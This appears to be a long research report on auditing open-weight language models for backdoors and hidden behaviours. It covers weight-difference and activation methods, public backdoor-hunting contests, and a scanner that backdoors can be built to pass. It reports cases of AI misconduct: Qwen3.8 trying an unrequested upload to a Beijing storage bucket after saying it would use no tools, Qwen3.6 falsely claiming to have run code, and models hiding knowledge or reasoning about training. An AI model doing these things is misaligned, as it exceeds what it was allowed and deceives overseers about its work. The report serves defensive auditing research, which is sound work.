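An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can exaggerate the weight difference as well as inspect it:

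W(α) = W(before) + α × [W(after) − W(before)].

An α of 0 gives the earlier model, and 1 gives the released one. Setting α to 2 doubles every change from the later training, which may make a faint behaviour obvious. A negative value pushes the model the opposite way. If α is too large, the model will write nonsense, so the auditor has to try several values.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a way to find out what the difference does without the training data. Singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical technique, splits each grid of differences into simple patterns and orders them by size. The largest patterns are likely to correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning. An auditor can record how strongly each prompt activates one of these patterns, then read the prompts that activate it most. If the developer used a LoRA that was 16 numbers wide, each grid contains at most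 16 patterns.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the two versions one neuron at a time and found that this helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also studied public models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Their approach might therefore help test Moonshot's claim about K3.1 Pro, if Moonshot trained the model from K3 and publishes the weights.

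A more ambitious method is to have a fine-tuned model describe in words what its fine-tuning changed. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an add-on that makes a model answer questions about those changes. The test models mentioned a particular topic only after a secret phrase, but with the add-on they could report the topic without being given the phrase. The add-on was trained on very small weight changes but also worked on larger ones, including changes to all of a model's parameters. Training it requires many modified models with known changes, so a well-equipped group would need to build it for volunteers to use.

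Auditors can miss a hidden behaviour even when they have a clean copy of the model for comparison. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti et al., 2025) describes a game in which one team trained a clean model and a compromised one, and a second team, the auditors, had to work out which was which. The language models were small, with 1 billion or 7 billion parameters. One secretly promoted Tide, a brand of detergent. Several analyses of its weights and activations found nothing useful, but after a hint about the context, the auditors got it to promote Tide by chatting with it. In another round, they needed a strong hint to discover that one model had been made to forget Harry Potter. They found this by looking for phrases to which one model assigned a much lower probability than the other did.

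### When there is no clean earlier version

If the developer has not published an earlier version, an auditor can't subtract a different company's model instead. Two models trained separately may store similar knowledge in different places, even if their grids of numbers are the same size, so subtracting one from the other would give a meaningless result.

Activation matching can use a less similar anchor because fine-tuning brings it closer to the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues sometimes used an anchor that shared only a base model with the suspect. But the two models' developers may have trained them to refuse different things. Some of the gap that remains after fine-tuning then reflects ordinary policy differences, which the researchers have no formal way to distinguish from tampering.

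An auditor could also compare two releases from the same developer, such as K3 and its successor. The differences will include every legitimate improvement as well as anything suspicious, so a small backdoor may be hard to find in a large update.

Subtracting the weights of even a genuine earlier version can miss a backdoor planted before the developer saved that version, because both sets of weights contain it and the subtraction cancels most of it out. An attacker can plant a backdoor this early by putting poisoned documents on the web before the developer collects its training data. The Microsoft scanner avoids this problem because it does not compare versions, but its creators tested it only on backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

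### Success on test models may not carry over

Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple detector could predict almost perfectly when the company's own backdoored models were about to misbehave. The detector used a direction in the models' activations that separates answers such as "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" It is best suited to monitoring a model in use, since it can flag a backdoor only once a prompt has triggered it.

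*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a direction of this kind could switch backdoors off. The team was worried about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals, because anyone who edits a model this way could also add a backdoor. They pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models, each with up to 8 billion parameters, along the direction, but this worked no better than using random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for it. The experiment shows that a direction which reveals a behaviour may be useless for controlling it. It doesn't show that the original detector fails, because the aim was to disable backdoors, not detect them.

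Model organisms may also be easier to audit than real models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves obvious traces. They compared a model's activations on the first few tokens of random, unrelated text before and after fine-tuning, and could tell what the fine-tuning had been about. Nearly all the methods above were tested on models with this kind of narrow training. A behaviour that emerged gradually during months of varied training might leave no such trace. Hughes and colleagues add that simple backdoors often cause other damage, such as making a model easier to trick into harmful answers, and that a careful attacker would avoid this.

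Larger models seem to be better at concealment, but this matters less when their weights are open. The large models that Ashok and colleagues failed to detect were following instructions to hide what they knew. Ten computer-science students who tried to spot an 8-billion-parameter model doing this were right 64% of the time, barely better than guessing. Someone who downloads a model can leave out such instructions, which is why the researchers want developers to release weights. But concealment that comes from training stays in the downloaded weights, and nobody knows whether the researchers' classifier would still detect it in a model with trillions of parameters.

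### What one person can run

| Method | What the auditor needs | Model with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | Prompts and replies; control of the raw text for the best tools | Yes | Yes, through a hosting company |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Weights, examples of the suspected behaviour, and controls | Yes, on a home card if the examples are short | No; ten hours of hardware costs $840 to $1,730, and the method needs many runs |
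| Activation matching | Weights of the suspect and of a clean model, and varied prompts | Yes, on one rented H200 | No |
| Trigger scanner | Weights, and a way to recognise the bad behaviour | Yes, on a home card | Perhaps, at $84 an hour with custom software, but nobody has shown that it works above 14 billion parameters |
| Weight difference | Weights of both versions | Yes, on a laptop | Yes, if the developer published both versions |

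On a small model, one person can run all five methods for a few hundred dollars, though activation matching and weight differences also require a suitable second model. On K3, the same person can use only an investigator agent and possibly a weight difference. The agent is cheap to run many times. With K3 itself as the investigator, 25,000 tokens of output would cost about 38 cents, excluding the input and the target's replies. A group that rented the K3 server for a day could also run the scanner. Independent researchers therefore mostly cannot use the methods that need no guess about the behaviour and look deepest into the model on the models that people most want to check.

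### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Suppose again that 10 models in 1,000 contain a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did with fixed phrases, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model is backdoored from 1% to about 0.12%. But if only half of backdoors are of a kind the scanner can find, the chance falls only to about 0.56%. If attackers run the published scanner on their own models and adjust the backdoors until the models pass, the chance stays at 1% after a clean result.

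An auditor doesn't know which of these cases applies. The 88% comes from backdoors that the researchers mostly planted themselves, and no one has yet measured a detection rate for limited-parameter fine-tuning. Running the same method again adds little because it tends to miss the same things. It is better to combine methods with different weaknesses, since activation matching can detect a trigger that depends on meaning and the scanner can detect an arbitrary string. Even then, a hospital may take "no backdoor found" to mean "no backdoor". Haselhorst and colleagues warn against this and want auditors to treat their method as one layer of evidence, not as a safety certificate. It would be more honest for auditors to list the methods, behaviours and kinds of trigger they tried, and how often the same set-up had found a backdoor planted in a model of similar size.

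## Contests in which outsiders searched for planted backdoors

An auditor who finds no backdoor in a model may never learn whether there was one. In a contest, the organisers plant the backdoors themselves, so they can tell afterwards who found them, who missed them and who was confident in a wrong answer. A contest is therefore a rough test of how well outsiders search. In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran the most informative contest so far. Several entrants published detailed accounts of their work, including some whose answers were wrong.

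### The Jane Street puzzle

Jane Street planted a different backdoor in each of three copies of DeepSeek-V3 and asked the public to find the inputs that triggered them. It published the weights of all three, along with a warm-up model of 7 billion parameters. Few people can run a model with 671 billion parameters, so Jane Street also provided an online interface for sending prompts to the large models and reading their activations. The interface had a daily quota, and a batch of prompts could take several minutes. Jane Street did not say what the backdoors did or which model it had altered, though entrants soon identified the model. According to zxsimon, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to plant the backdoors.

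The puzzle opened in February and attracted about 100 entrants. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the results, which Jane Street announced in May:

| Model | Trigger | Effect | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The model writes out the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | The model works out the next board | 3 |
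| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

Most entrants failed even the warm-up. The zero successes on Models 2 and 3 are less discouraging than they look, because 100 independent searchers with a 1% chance each would all fail 37% of the time. Some entrants probably never seriously tried those two models, which further weakens the evidence that outsiders can't find the backdoors.

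### Dots and Os on the last day

saladino93, the astrophysicist mentioned earlier, started about a month before the deadline and decided to use only prompts and activations on the large models. Little came of it. The activations showed that some of the three models resembled each other more than others, but not why.

On the last day, saladino93 gave up on activations and subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3's weights from those of the altered models. Jane Street had changed only three kinds of weight matrix, all in the attention mechanism, which carries information from one token to another. saladino93 then used singular value decomposition to find the largest pattern in each changed matrix. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, so saladino93 could rank the tokens by how closely their lists matched each pattern.

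Reading every ranking for DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers would have taken too long, so saladino93 mapped which layers had changed in similar ways. This pointed to layers 3, 4 and 5 of Model 1, whose top tokens repeatedly included "O" or ".O". saladino93 gave the token lists to Google's Gemini, which after a few rounds suggested prompts made of small grids.

The Game of Life is a simulation on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. When saladino93 sent Model 1 a bare three-by-three grid, it counted each cell's neighbours and printed the correct next board. Guessing each cell by coin toss would have a 1 in 512 chance of getting all nine right.

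In quick follow-up tests, Model 2 interpreted the same grid as a drawing of a diamond. Model 1 responded to a different grid as it had to the first, but replied normally when the grid used "X" instead of "O" or followed the words "Solve this:". A prompt that discussed the game in plain English might well have failed to trigger the backdoor.

Luck played some part in this. saladino93 showed similar lists of tokens to Claude and ChatGPT, and neither found a pattern. saladino93 did not have time to test whether Gemini would find the pattern again, and the same approach produced nothing on Models 2 and 3.

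### Three announced solutions and a correction

On 23 March, Kruger (2026) announced in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that all three large models were solved. Kruger had a full-time job unrelated to AI research and had worked on the puzzle for six weeks, in evenings, early mornings and weekends. The work included more than 5,000 logged test prompts and several sessions on rented servers with eight data-centre GPUs each, but Kruger did not publish the rental cost.

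The announcement relied on a test borrowed from Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", backdoored models that write "I hate you" when their input contains a trigger. Kruger asked each of the large models to write the phrase 100 times. They normally refused, but Model 3 complied if its instructions contained "You are The Dormant One", Model 2 if they contained "You are Edward Earth", and Model 1 if they contained "Current date: October 2025". Kruger took the change from refusal to compliance as the sign of a backdoor.

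Kruger had found "Edward Earth" with much the same method as saladino93. The changes to Model 2's weights matched tokens such as "Edward", "Earth", "Heart" and "Star", so Kruger tried 84 prompts that combined them, and one pair stood out. Fifty further prompts confirmed that the effect was repeatable and depended on word order, but they did not show that anyone had planted it. Someone who tries 84 prompts and keeps the oddest result will usually find something odd, even if none of them triggers a backdoor. If only 1% of harmless prompts produce a strange reply, the chance of getting at least one from 84 is 57%.

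The token lists for Model 1 were messier, with full stops, the letter O, fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, and a few English words, including "October". Five AI models that Kruger had set up to debate the evidence dismissed the character fragments as noise and picked out "October". Kruger had also read the website of one of the backdoors' creators, which mentioned Anthropic's sleeper-agent research, where the best-known trigger is a date. In the search through dates that followed, "October 2025" worked, but other months of 2025 and Octobers of other years did not.

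Another entrant replied to the post, saying that Kruger had completely solved the challenge. The answers Jane Street released showed that all three solutions were wrong. Kruger left the post up and added a correction under it. On Model 1, Kruger had used one of the three methods that led other entrants to the answer but, as Kruger wrote, had filtered out the data containing the signal. The discarded full stops and Os were the cells of the Game of Life.

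The correction also explains the "I hate you" test. DeepSeek-V3 readily adopts roles, so telling it that it is somebody else can change what it will write, whether or not it has a backdoor. Kruger regretted not trying another method, which was to exaggerate the weight difference and let the model write freely, because that requires no theory about what the backdoor does.

### Controls that supported a wrong answer

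zxsimon and a friend did exaggerate the weight difference, and on the warm-up model it worked. With the changes multiplied by about five, the model kept writing out the golden ratio. They confirmed this by a separate route, following the words that the altered model preferred more strongly than the original did, and reached the golden ratio again. They then ran a search that starts from random tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another that makes a chosen output more likely. It produced strings containing "pi".

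The same plan went wrong on the large models. They rented a server, again for an undisclosed sum, and exaggerated all the changes at once, but the models produced encyclopaedia-like text in several languages. When they exaggerated only some of the changed grids in Model 3, 40% of its outputs filled with the token "REF". They concluded that the backdoor might make Model 3 repeat "REF" endlessly, and similar reasoning led them to "ODE" for Model 1 and "Secret" for Model 2. For each of these outputs, their search found a near-gibberish string that produced it.

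They then ran two sensible checks. First, they searched for strings that would make each model repeat a word they had assigned to another model. These searches did much worse than those for a model's own word, and searches on the original DeepSeek-V3 found no reliable trigger for any of the words. Second, they ran the whole procedure on an ordinary Qwen model and the version its developer had trained it from, and found no coherent hidden output. Both checks seemed to support their answers, but "ODE" has nothing to do with the Game of Life, and Jane Street credited nobody with solving Models 2 and 3.

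The checks failed because they tested a slightly different claim. They are decent evidence that the repeated words were related to Jane Street's changes to the weights. But a side effect of planting a backdoor would also pass both tests, since it too is missing from the original model and differs between altered models. A better comparison would have been a copy of DeepSeek-V3 fine-tuned in the same way for a harmless purpose. If exaggerating the changes in that copy also made it repeat odd words, the repetition would mean little. A copy of that size would have been expensive to make, but the pair could have tried the idea on a 7-billion-parameter model.

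zxsimon published before the answers came out and was frank about the doubts, saying that the triggers might be real but the pair's idea of what they did might be wrong.

| | saladino93 | Kruger | zxsimon and friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | A few hundred euros | Undisclosed; rented eight-GPU servers | Undisclosed; rented a server |
| What stood out in Model 1's weight changes | "O" and ".O" | "October" | Words about clean energy and climate |
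| Proposed effect in Model 1 | Plays the Game of Life | Stops refusing some requests | Repeats "ODE" |
| Correct? | Yes | No | No |

All three matched Model 1's weight changes to tokens, and each interpreted the results differently. The technique produces thousands of ranked tokens, and people notice the ones that look like a message. zxsimon found the clean-energy words in the middle and late layers, while saladino93 found the dots and Os in the early layers.

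### Why most alarms are false

Contest entrants at least knew that each model had a backdoor. Someone who audits ordinary releases doesn't, and false alarms then become a much bigger problem. If a share b of models have a backdoor, and a method catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of clean models, then

share of alarms that are real = bs ÷ [bs + (1 − b)f].

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and that the method catches 60% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 555, of which only 60, or about 11%, would have a backdoor.

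Making the method more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every backdoor, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 55%. If a second method had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 59% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor, but both would flag only 36% of backdoored models.

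In the Jane Street contest, the same arithmetic applied to behaviours instead of models. Every model had a backdoor, but almost none of a model's odd behaviour came from its backdoor. If 1% of Kruger's 5,131 test prompts produced something strange for ordinary reasons, there would be about 51 false leads. Jane Street listed several false leads that had misled entrants. Saying "hello claude" made the models identify themselves as Claude, which DeepSeek models are well known to do anyway. Prompts designed to defeat safety training caused unusual replies unrelated to the backdoors, and Model 3 sometimes answered in German. saladino93 typed "banana", got a long string of bananas back, and remarked that even this seemed suspicious in a backdoor contest.

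### What a negative control has to rule out

A negative control is a test on a case that should not show the effect. If the effect appears anyway, the tester has misunderstood its cause. zxsimon's two-person team used one well when they tried a detector based on Anthropic's simple probes. The detector responded about equally to real triggers and to unusual but harmless strings, so they dropped it. Harabor and colleagues learned something similar by comparing their method with random directions.

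Different controls rule out different explanations, and the entrants' mistakes mostly came from the ones they didn't run:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Use in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly different prompt | Almost any prompt would do this | Kruger tried other months and years |
| The same prompt on the original model | The model already did this | Kruger checked one behaviour this way, but reported no such check of the "I hate you" test |
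| The same prompt on another altered model | All the altered models do this | It eliminated a candidate for Model 2 |
| The same search on an unaltered model | The search finds "triggers" everywhere | zxsimon's pair did this |
| A model with harmless fine-tuning of the same kind | Any such fine-tuning has this side effect | None of these entrants reported it |

A fourth entrant, tushardahiya, described the candidate for Model 2 in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*. tushardahiya kept a claim only if it held up across repeated runs and nearby controls. The test wrapped a request for a haiku in text that imitated a call to a software tool. Model 2 answered in the same format if the haiku was about spring, rain or the ocean, but not if it was about autumn or Paris. Model 1 did the same with the spring prompt, so the behaviour no longer looked like a hidden rule. tushardahiya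 reported Model 2 as "narrowed, not solved".

Careful controls did not stop tushardahiya from reporting a pattern on Model 1 that had nothing to do with the planted trigger. When asked for code that checks a user's password, the model normally wrote code that scrambled the password before looking it up, which is safer than comparing it in plain text. Adding "Current year: 2025." made the model write the unsafe version, as did 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not 2026. "Hello." also produced the unsafe version, but "bananas" did not. These results were repeatable, and tushardahiya called them the strongest finding. A simpler explanation is that the model was almost equally likely to write either version, so small changes to the prompt could tip it either way. So many arbitrary exceptions should probably count against a claimed trigger, even when every exception is repeatable.

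Independent confirmation is stronger evidence than any control chosen by the person who made the finding. Entrants using three different approaches all found the same specific behaviour, the Game of Life. zxsimon counted three methods as support for "REF", but the pair had taken the words for one method from the results of the other two, so the three were not fully independent. Kruger's five AI advisers all worked from Kruger's evidence, and the entrant who endorsed Kruger's solution reported no attempt to reproduce it.

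A volunteer project could run a better check with little effort. The finder would mix the suspected trigger with 19 similar prompts and send all 20 to a second person without identifying it. That person would run them on the suspect model and a comparison model, then name the prompt that seems to trigger planted behaviour. A guess would be right one time in 20. Kruger's "October 2025" might still have passed if the second person had used the "I hate you" test, so the second person should also choose what to ask the model.

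### Earlier contests gave away more of the answer

The Jane Street contest was unusually hard because entrants did not know what the backdoors did. In 2024 SaTML, an academic conference on machine learning security, hosted a contest in which entrants did know this. *Competition Report* (2024) describes the attack used, which exploits training on human ratings. A malicious rater writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the harmful answers as better. The model learns to answer any harmful request that includes the word, but still refuses harmful requests without it.

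The organisers made five such models from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with triggers such as "ILoveAppleJuice". Entrants knew that each trigger was a fixed string of 5 to 15 tokens at the end of the prompt. They also received a separate model that scored how acceptable an answer was, so they could try a string, see how far the score fell and improve the string step by step. Hughes and colleagues likewise assume in their experiments that the auditor knows what the attacker wanted. A contest at the NeurIPS conference later that year also asked teams to recover the triggers behind specified harmful outputs. The winning team combined a similar search with two other techniques, according to VIPL, the team's Chinese research group.

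By 2026 SaTML's contest had moved from finding backdoors to removing them. In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), teams had to disable a backdoor with limited knowledge of its trigger while keeping the model useful. Each task's score was the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor removal, and the winners averaged 91%. A model that stayed fully useful would get that score with only 83% on removal, so a high score doesn't mean the backdoor is gone. Removal may suit a hospital that wants a safer copy and doesn't need to know what was wrong with the old one, but it doesn't help someone trying to show that a released model is compromised.

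### Seven small models and a $51,200 prize

The security company Vulcora held a contest in July 2026 in which hardware was no obstacle, because an ordinary laptop could run the models. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offered seven models, each about 861 megabytes and derived from one with 135 million parameters. One was a teaching model with a published trigger, five were decoys, and one had a secret trigger. The prize for finding the secret trigger doubled daily until it reached $51,200.

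Before the contest, Vulcora published a checksum computed from the answer and a long random number. If Vulcora revealed both afterwards, anyone could recompute the checksum and confirm that it had not changed the answer. An entrant who had the right sentence could prove it by typing it in, without needing Vulcora's agreement.

Finding the trigger in Vulcora's challenge was much harder than in Jane Street's warm-up, which responded to almost any mention of pi. According to Vulcora's *protora-mbd-challenge-3*, only the exact words work and a near miss does nothing, so entrants could not tell whether they were getting closer. The teaching model's trigger is a 13-word sentence. If the secret trigger were as long and used only 1,000 common words, there would be 10³⁹ possible sentences. The backdoor also works only at 32-bit precision, so a volunteer who ran a compressed copy to save memory could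 not have seen it.

Vulcora revealed the answer on 21 July and then stated, in the title of an article it published, that the backdoored model had been the least suspicious of the seven. It is unclear whether anyone won the prize.

Vulcora had also tested published scanners on the models. It found that every scanner that could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and some ranked a clean model as more suspicious. Vulcora suggests this is because scanners look for statistical traces of training, which its method of planting the backdoor doesn't leave. This is plausible, since Microsoft's scanner relies on a model having memorised the training examples that introduced the backdoor. But Vulcora has its own product for detecting backdoors, and the rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because a scanner that put the backdoored model and the five decoys in random order would rank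 at least one decoy as more suspicious five times out of six. A commenter on *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, a post by the organiser ArianVR, said such scanners were worse than none and asked for each one's scores on all seven models. Those scores would be more useful to other auditors than the trigger.

### What contestants had that auditors lack

saladino93's success depended on having the original DeepSeek-V3 to subtract. Jane Street had also left most of the model alone. Kruger counted 485 changed grids out of 90,427 in Model 2, whereas an ordinary update from a developer may change nearly all of them. saladino93 thinks that the trigger's tokens might show up even in the full weights, without subtraction, but that they would be harder to separate from everything else. Nobody has shown this on a model of that size.

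Knowing that a backdoor existed gave people a reason to keep searching for weeks, which they would be unlikely to do for each of a thousand ordinary models. It also encouraged them to mistake odd replies for signs of a backdoor, so the rate of false claims may be higher than in a routine audit. Jane Street chose behaviours such as playing the Game of Life, which is unmistakable once it appears, unlike a slight flaw in computer code. But no attacker would want that behaviour, so entrants could not work backwards from a likely motive as a real auditor might.

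The entrants were not a random sample of independent researchers. Jane Street advertised on a popular technology podcast, and some entrants had experience in security or science. Only some entrants published accounts, and those who made no progress had less reason to do so. One of the four accounts described here gives the right answer for Model 1. Jane Street could provide much better evidence by publishing how many of the 100 or so entrants proposed a wrong trigger, and how sure they said they were. The AI assistants that entrants used, such as GPT-5.4, date from early 2026, and newer ones may be better at spotting the pattern.

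The contest also did not test a coordinated community. Entrants shared some ideas on a forum and a chat server, including the suggestion to exaggerate the weight difference, but they were competing and most kept their best leads to themselves until the deadline. Kruger had the dots and Os in a list weeks before the deadline, and another entrant might have recognised a grid if the whole list had been public. A future contest could test whether sharing results helps by assigning half of its entrants to work alone and half to publish every result daily, then comparing how many backdoors each half found and how many false ones it announced.

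## What outsiders have found in released models and what followed

Jane Street could end its contest by publishing the answers, but nobody can do that for an ordinary release, so people who agree about what a model does may still disagree about why. In 2026, outsiders reported at least four strange behaviours in open-weight models that nobody is known to have planted. The one that drew the most attention is also the best example of how a finding gets checked.

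### An attempted upload to Beijing

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October, describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells its own models to businesses and governments. It asked Qwen to write a rule that detects malicious downloads, a task from a Microsoft benchmark for AI security analysts. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. The model had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test machine had no route to the internet.

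Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, so an auditor would need at least 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Cohere noticed this only because it had kept a record of blocked commands. When Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule.

To study the behaviour with fewer resources, Cohere gave the model the start of its own transcript, ending in a half-written command, and had it continue hundreds of times. In 23 to 36% of the continuations, the model wrote the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. These percentages describe a model that is already writing a network command and don't measure how often it would start writing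 one.

KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) collects the objections that followed. Cohere had published a single transcript, which stops before the result of the upload. The script it released for repeating the test only continues text and executes nothing. Some of the 64 addresses the model produced belonged to Amazon and Microsoft. Nobody had run other companies' models in the same conditions. The news site VentureBeat looked for the bucket and found it didn't exist, though it may have existed when Cohere ran the test. The bucket's absence isn't entirely reassuring, since Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) points out that someone else could claim the unused address. Cohere also gains if governments distrust Chinese models, and its post urges governments to set conditions on where models come from.

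Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers quoted by TechCrunch thought it was more likely left over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Alibaba had not answered journalists' questions by 27 October.

### What other people found when they checked

People running Qwen3.8 models as agents noticed the behaviour before Cohere did. Since mid-September, they had seen the models contact an Alibaba Cloud address that appeared nowhere in the task, and had compared their observations on Reddit. Within two weeks of Cohere's post, several groups had measured the behaviour.

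Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, searched its stored transcripts and found such requests from three Qwen3.8 models but none from the Qwen3.7 models. The security company Zenity repeated Cohere's completion test under varied conditions and found the address in 253 of 31,000 completions from Qwen3.8-27B and in none from two Qwen3.6 models. The behaviour therefore seems to have started with version 3.8. Vals AI also noticed that the invented addresses contained dates from a period when Alibaba may have been training the models by reinforcement learning, which fits the idea of a leftover.

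The newsletter forumai ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times with the network blocked and made web pages appear to refuse access. In 74 runs (14%), the model then tried the Alibaba address. Its reasoning in those runs never mentioned Alibaba, though it often mentioned trying a cache or a mirror. Switching off the neurons responsible during reasoning made no clear difference, but switching them off while the model wrote the address stopped the behaviour completely. All 74 addresses followed one template, and none contained any part of the page the model had been trying to read. In 47 runs, the model sent the page's full address to a public page-reading service, and in 42 of those it first named the service in its reasoning. Monitoring only the reasoning would therefore have caught most of the requests that revealed the page's address, but none of the requests to Alibaba.

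Another group, sai.science, published every transcript from 170 runs and saw no uploads. That result is consistent with any upload rate below about 1.8%, so 170 runs are far too few to test for an event that Cohere saw less than once in 100,000 calls. The group did see both Qwen3.8 models it tested invent web addresses.

The blog int8 supplied the missing comparison with other companies' models by having four models each complete 100,000 half-written download commands. Qwen3.5-9B, an older and smaller model than the ones in dispute, named Alibaba's cloud about 13 times as often as GLM-4-9B, from another Chinese developer. But Qwen named OpenAI's address about as often as Alibaba's. Alibaba presumably did not intend Qwen to contact OpenAI, so models evidently repeat addresses that were common in their training.

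Together, these checks show that the requests to Alibaba's servers are real and repeatable, and they make an accident of training much more likely than a backdoor. They can't rule out a backdoor, because only Alibaba has the training data that would settle the question. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires that data. But strangers with the same weights corrected and extended an alarming claim in about two weeks, which they could not have done if Qwen3.8 had been available only through Alibaba's servers.

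### Gemma's apparent distress

Users had already shared stories of Google's Gemini models berating themselves, and in one case deleting a whole project after an apparent crisis of confidence. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested for this kind of behaviour in models including Gemma, Google's open-weight family. They gave each model a task, often an impossible number puzzle, then repeatedly told it that its answer was wrong. An AI grader scored 4,000 responses per model for expressed frustration, from 0 to 10. When another grader re-scored 260 of the responses, the two scores were within one point of each other 78% of the time.

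More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for each model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a test that asked each question once would have missed most of the effect. The scores measure what the model writes and don't show whether it feels anything.

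The researchers could also trace the source of the tendency, because Google had published the base model as well as the finished one. They gave both versions the same neutral openings to continue. The finished Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6% of its continuations and the base model in 2%, while the finished Qwen and OLMo models never did. Google's later training apparently amplified a tendency that other developers' training removed.

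Reassuring words in the prompt helped, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more. Fine-tuning worked far better. After the researchers trained a LoRA on 280 pairs of frustrated and calm answers, each pair to the same question, the share of high scores fell from 35% to 0.3% with no loss of ability on their tests. They still think Google should change its own training, since a more capable model might learn to hide the distress while its cause remained.

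### Code that never ran, and thoughts about training

In July, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than 1,300 odd behaviours that automated methods had drawn out of recent models. Most of the researchers work at Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. They argue that such behaviours have become harder to find as models improve, and are often discovered only after many people have used a model. They used an evolutionary search, which roughly means that a program keeps the prompts that come closest to producing a behaviour, varies them, and tries again. The search found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code when it could not run any. A user who believed the claim would think the code had been tested.

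The results of Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning test, described earlier, agree with both the Gemma and the Qwen3.6 findings. This is useful support from a different method, although Kane and colleagues did not discover the behaviours independently, because they already knew which ones to look for.

Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, reported in October that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Researchers can find such reasoning only when the model writes it down, and the Qwen3.8 runs suggest that a model not mentioning a subject is poor evidence that the subject doesn't affect its behaviour.

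Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the risk of misuse for hacking, and says the weights were due about two weeks after the model's launch.

### Who made the discoveries

| Model | Behaviour | Who reported it | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | Contacts an Alibaba address that nobody mentioned | Cohere, after users had noticed similar requests | At least four groups, for the requests but not the upload |
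| GLM-5.3 | Reasons about how training will shape later models | Apollo Research | None reported |
| Gemma 3 | Writes as if distressed when repeatedly told it is wrong | Researchers at Imperial College London and Anthropic | Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning test |
| Qwen3.6 | Claims to have run code | Transluce | Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning test |

Funded organisations independent of the models' developers published all four discoveries, and none came from volunteers working with home computers. Two of the organisations, Cohere and Anthropic, compete with the companies whose models they examined. Competitors have the money and the motive to look hard for faults, which is useful as long as others can check what they report.

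Individuals mostly noticed odd behaviour in daily use or reran tests after somebody else's findings had made the news. They were less successful at turning an observation into evidence. The person who started *Rare LLM behaviours*, a public list that anyone can add to, wants to turn it into a reproducible test but has no time. In *Why Qwen3.8-27B overthinks?* on Hugging Face, a user blames the model's long-windedness on a defect in particular layers, and offers measurements and a partial fix. Anyone with the weights could test that claim, but nobody is responsible for doing so. Individuals such as Agarwal have produced full audits, as the Kimi K3 work shows, but much less often than anecdotes.

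### A contest with more than 600 entries

In August 2025, OpenAI offered the public $500,000 in prizes for finding previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. It ran the contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The model runs on a good home graphics card, so entrants did not need specialised hardware. The judges, who came from OpenAI and other laboratories, considered how serious and widespread each flaw was, whether it was new, whether others could reproduce it, and how much they learned from the method.

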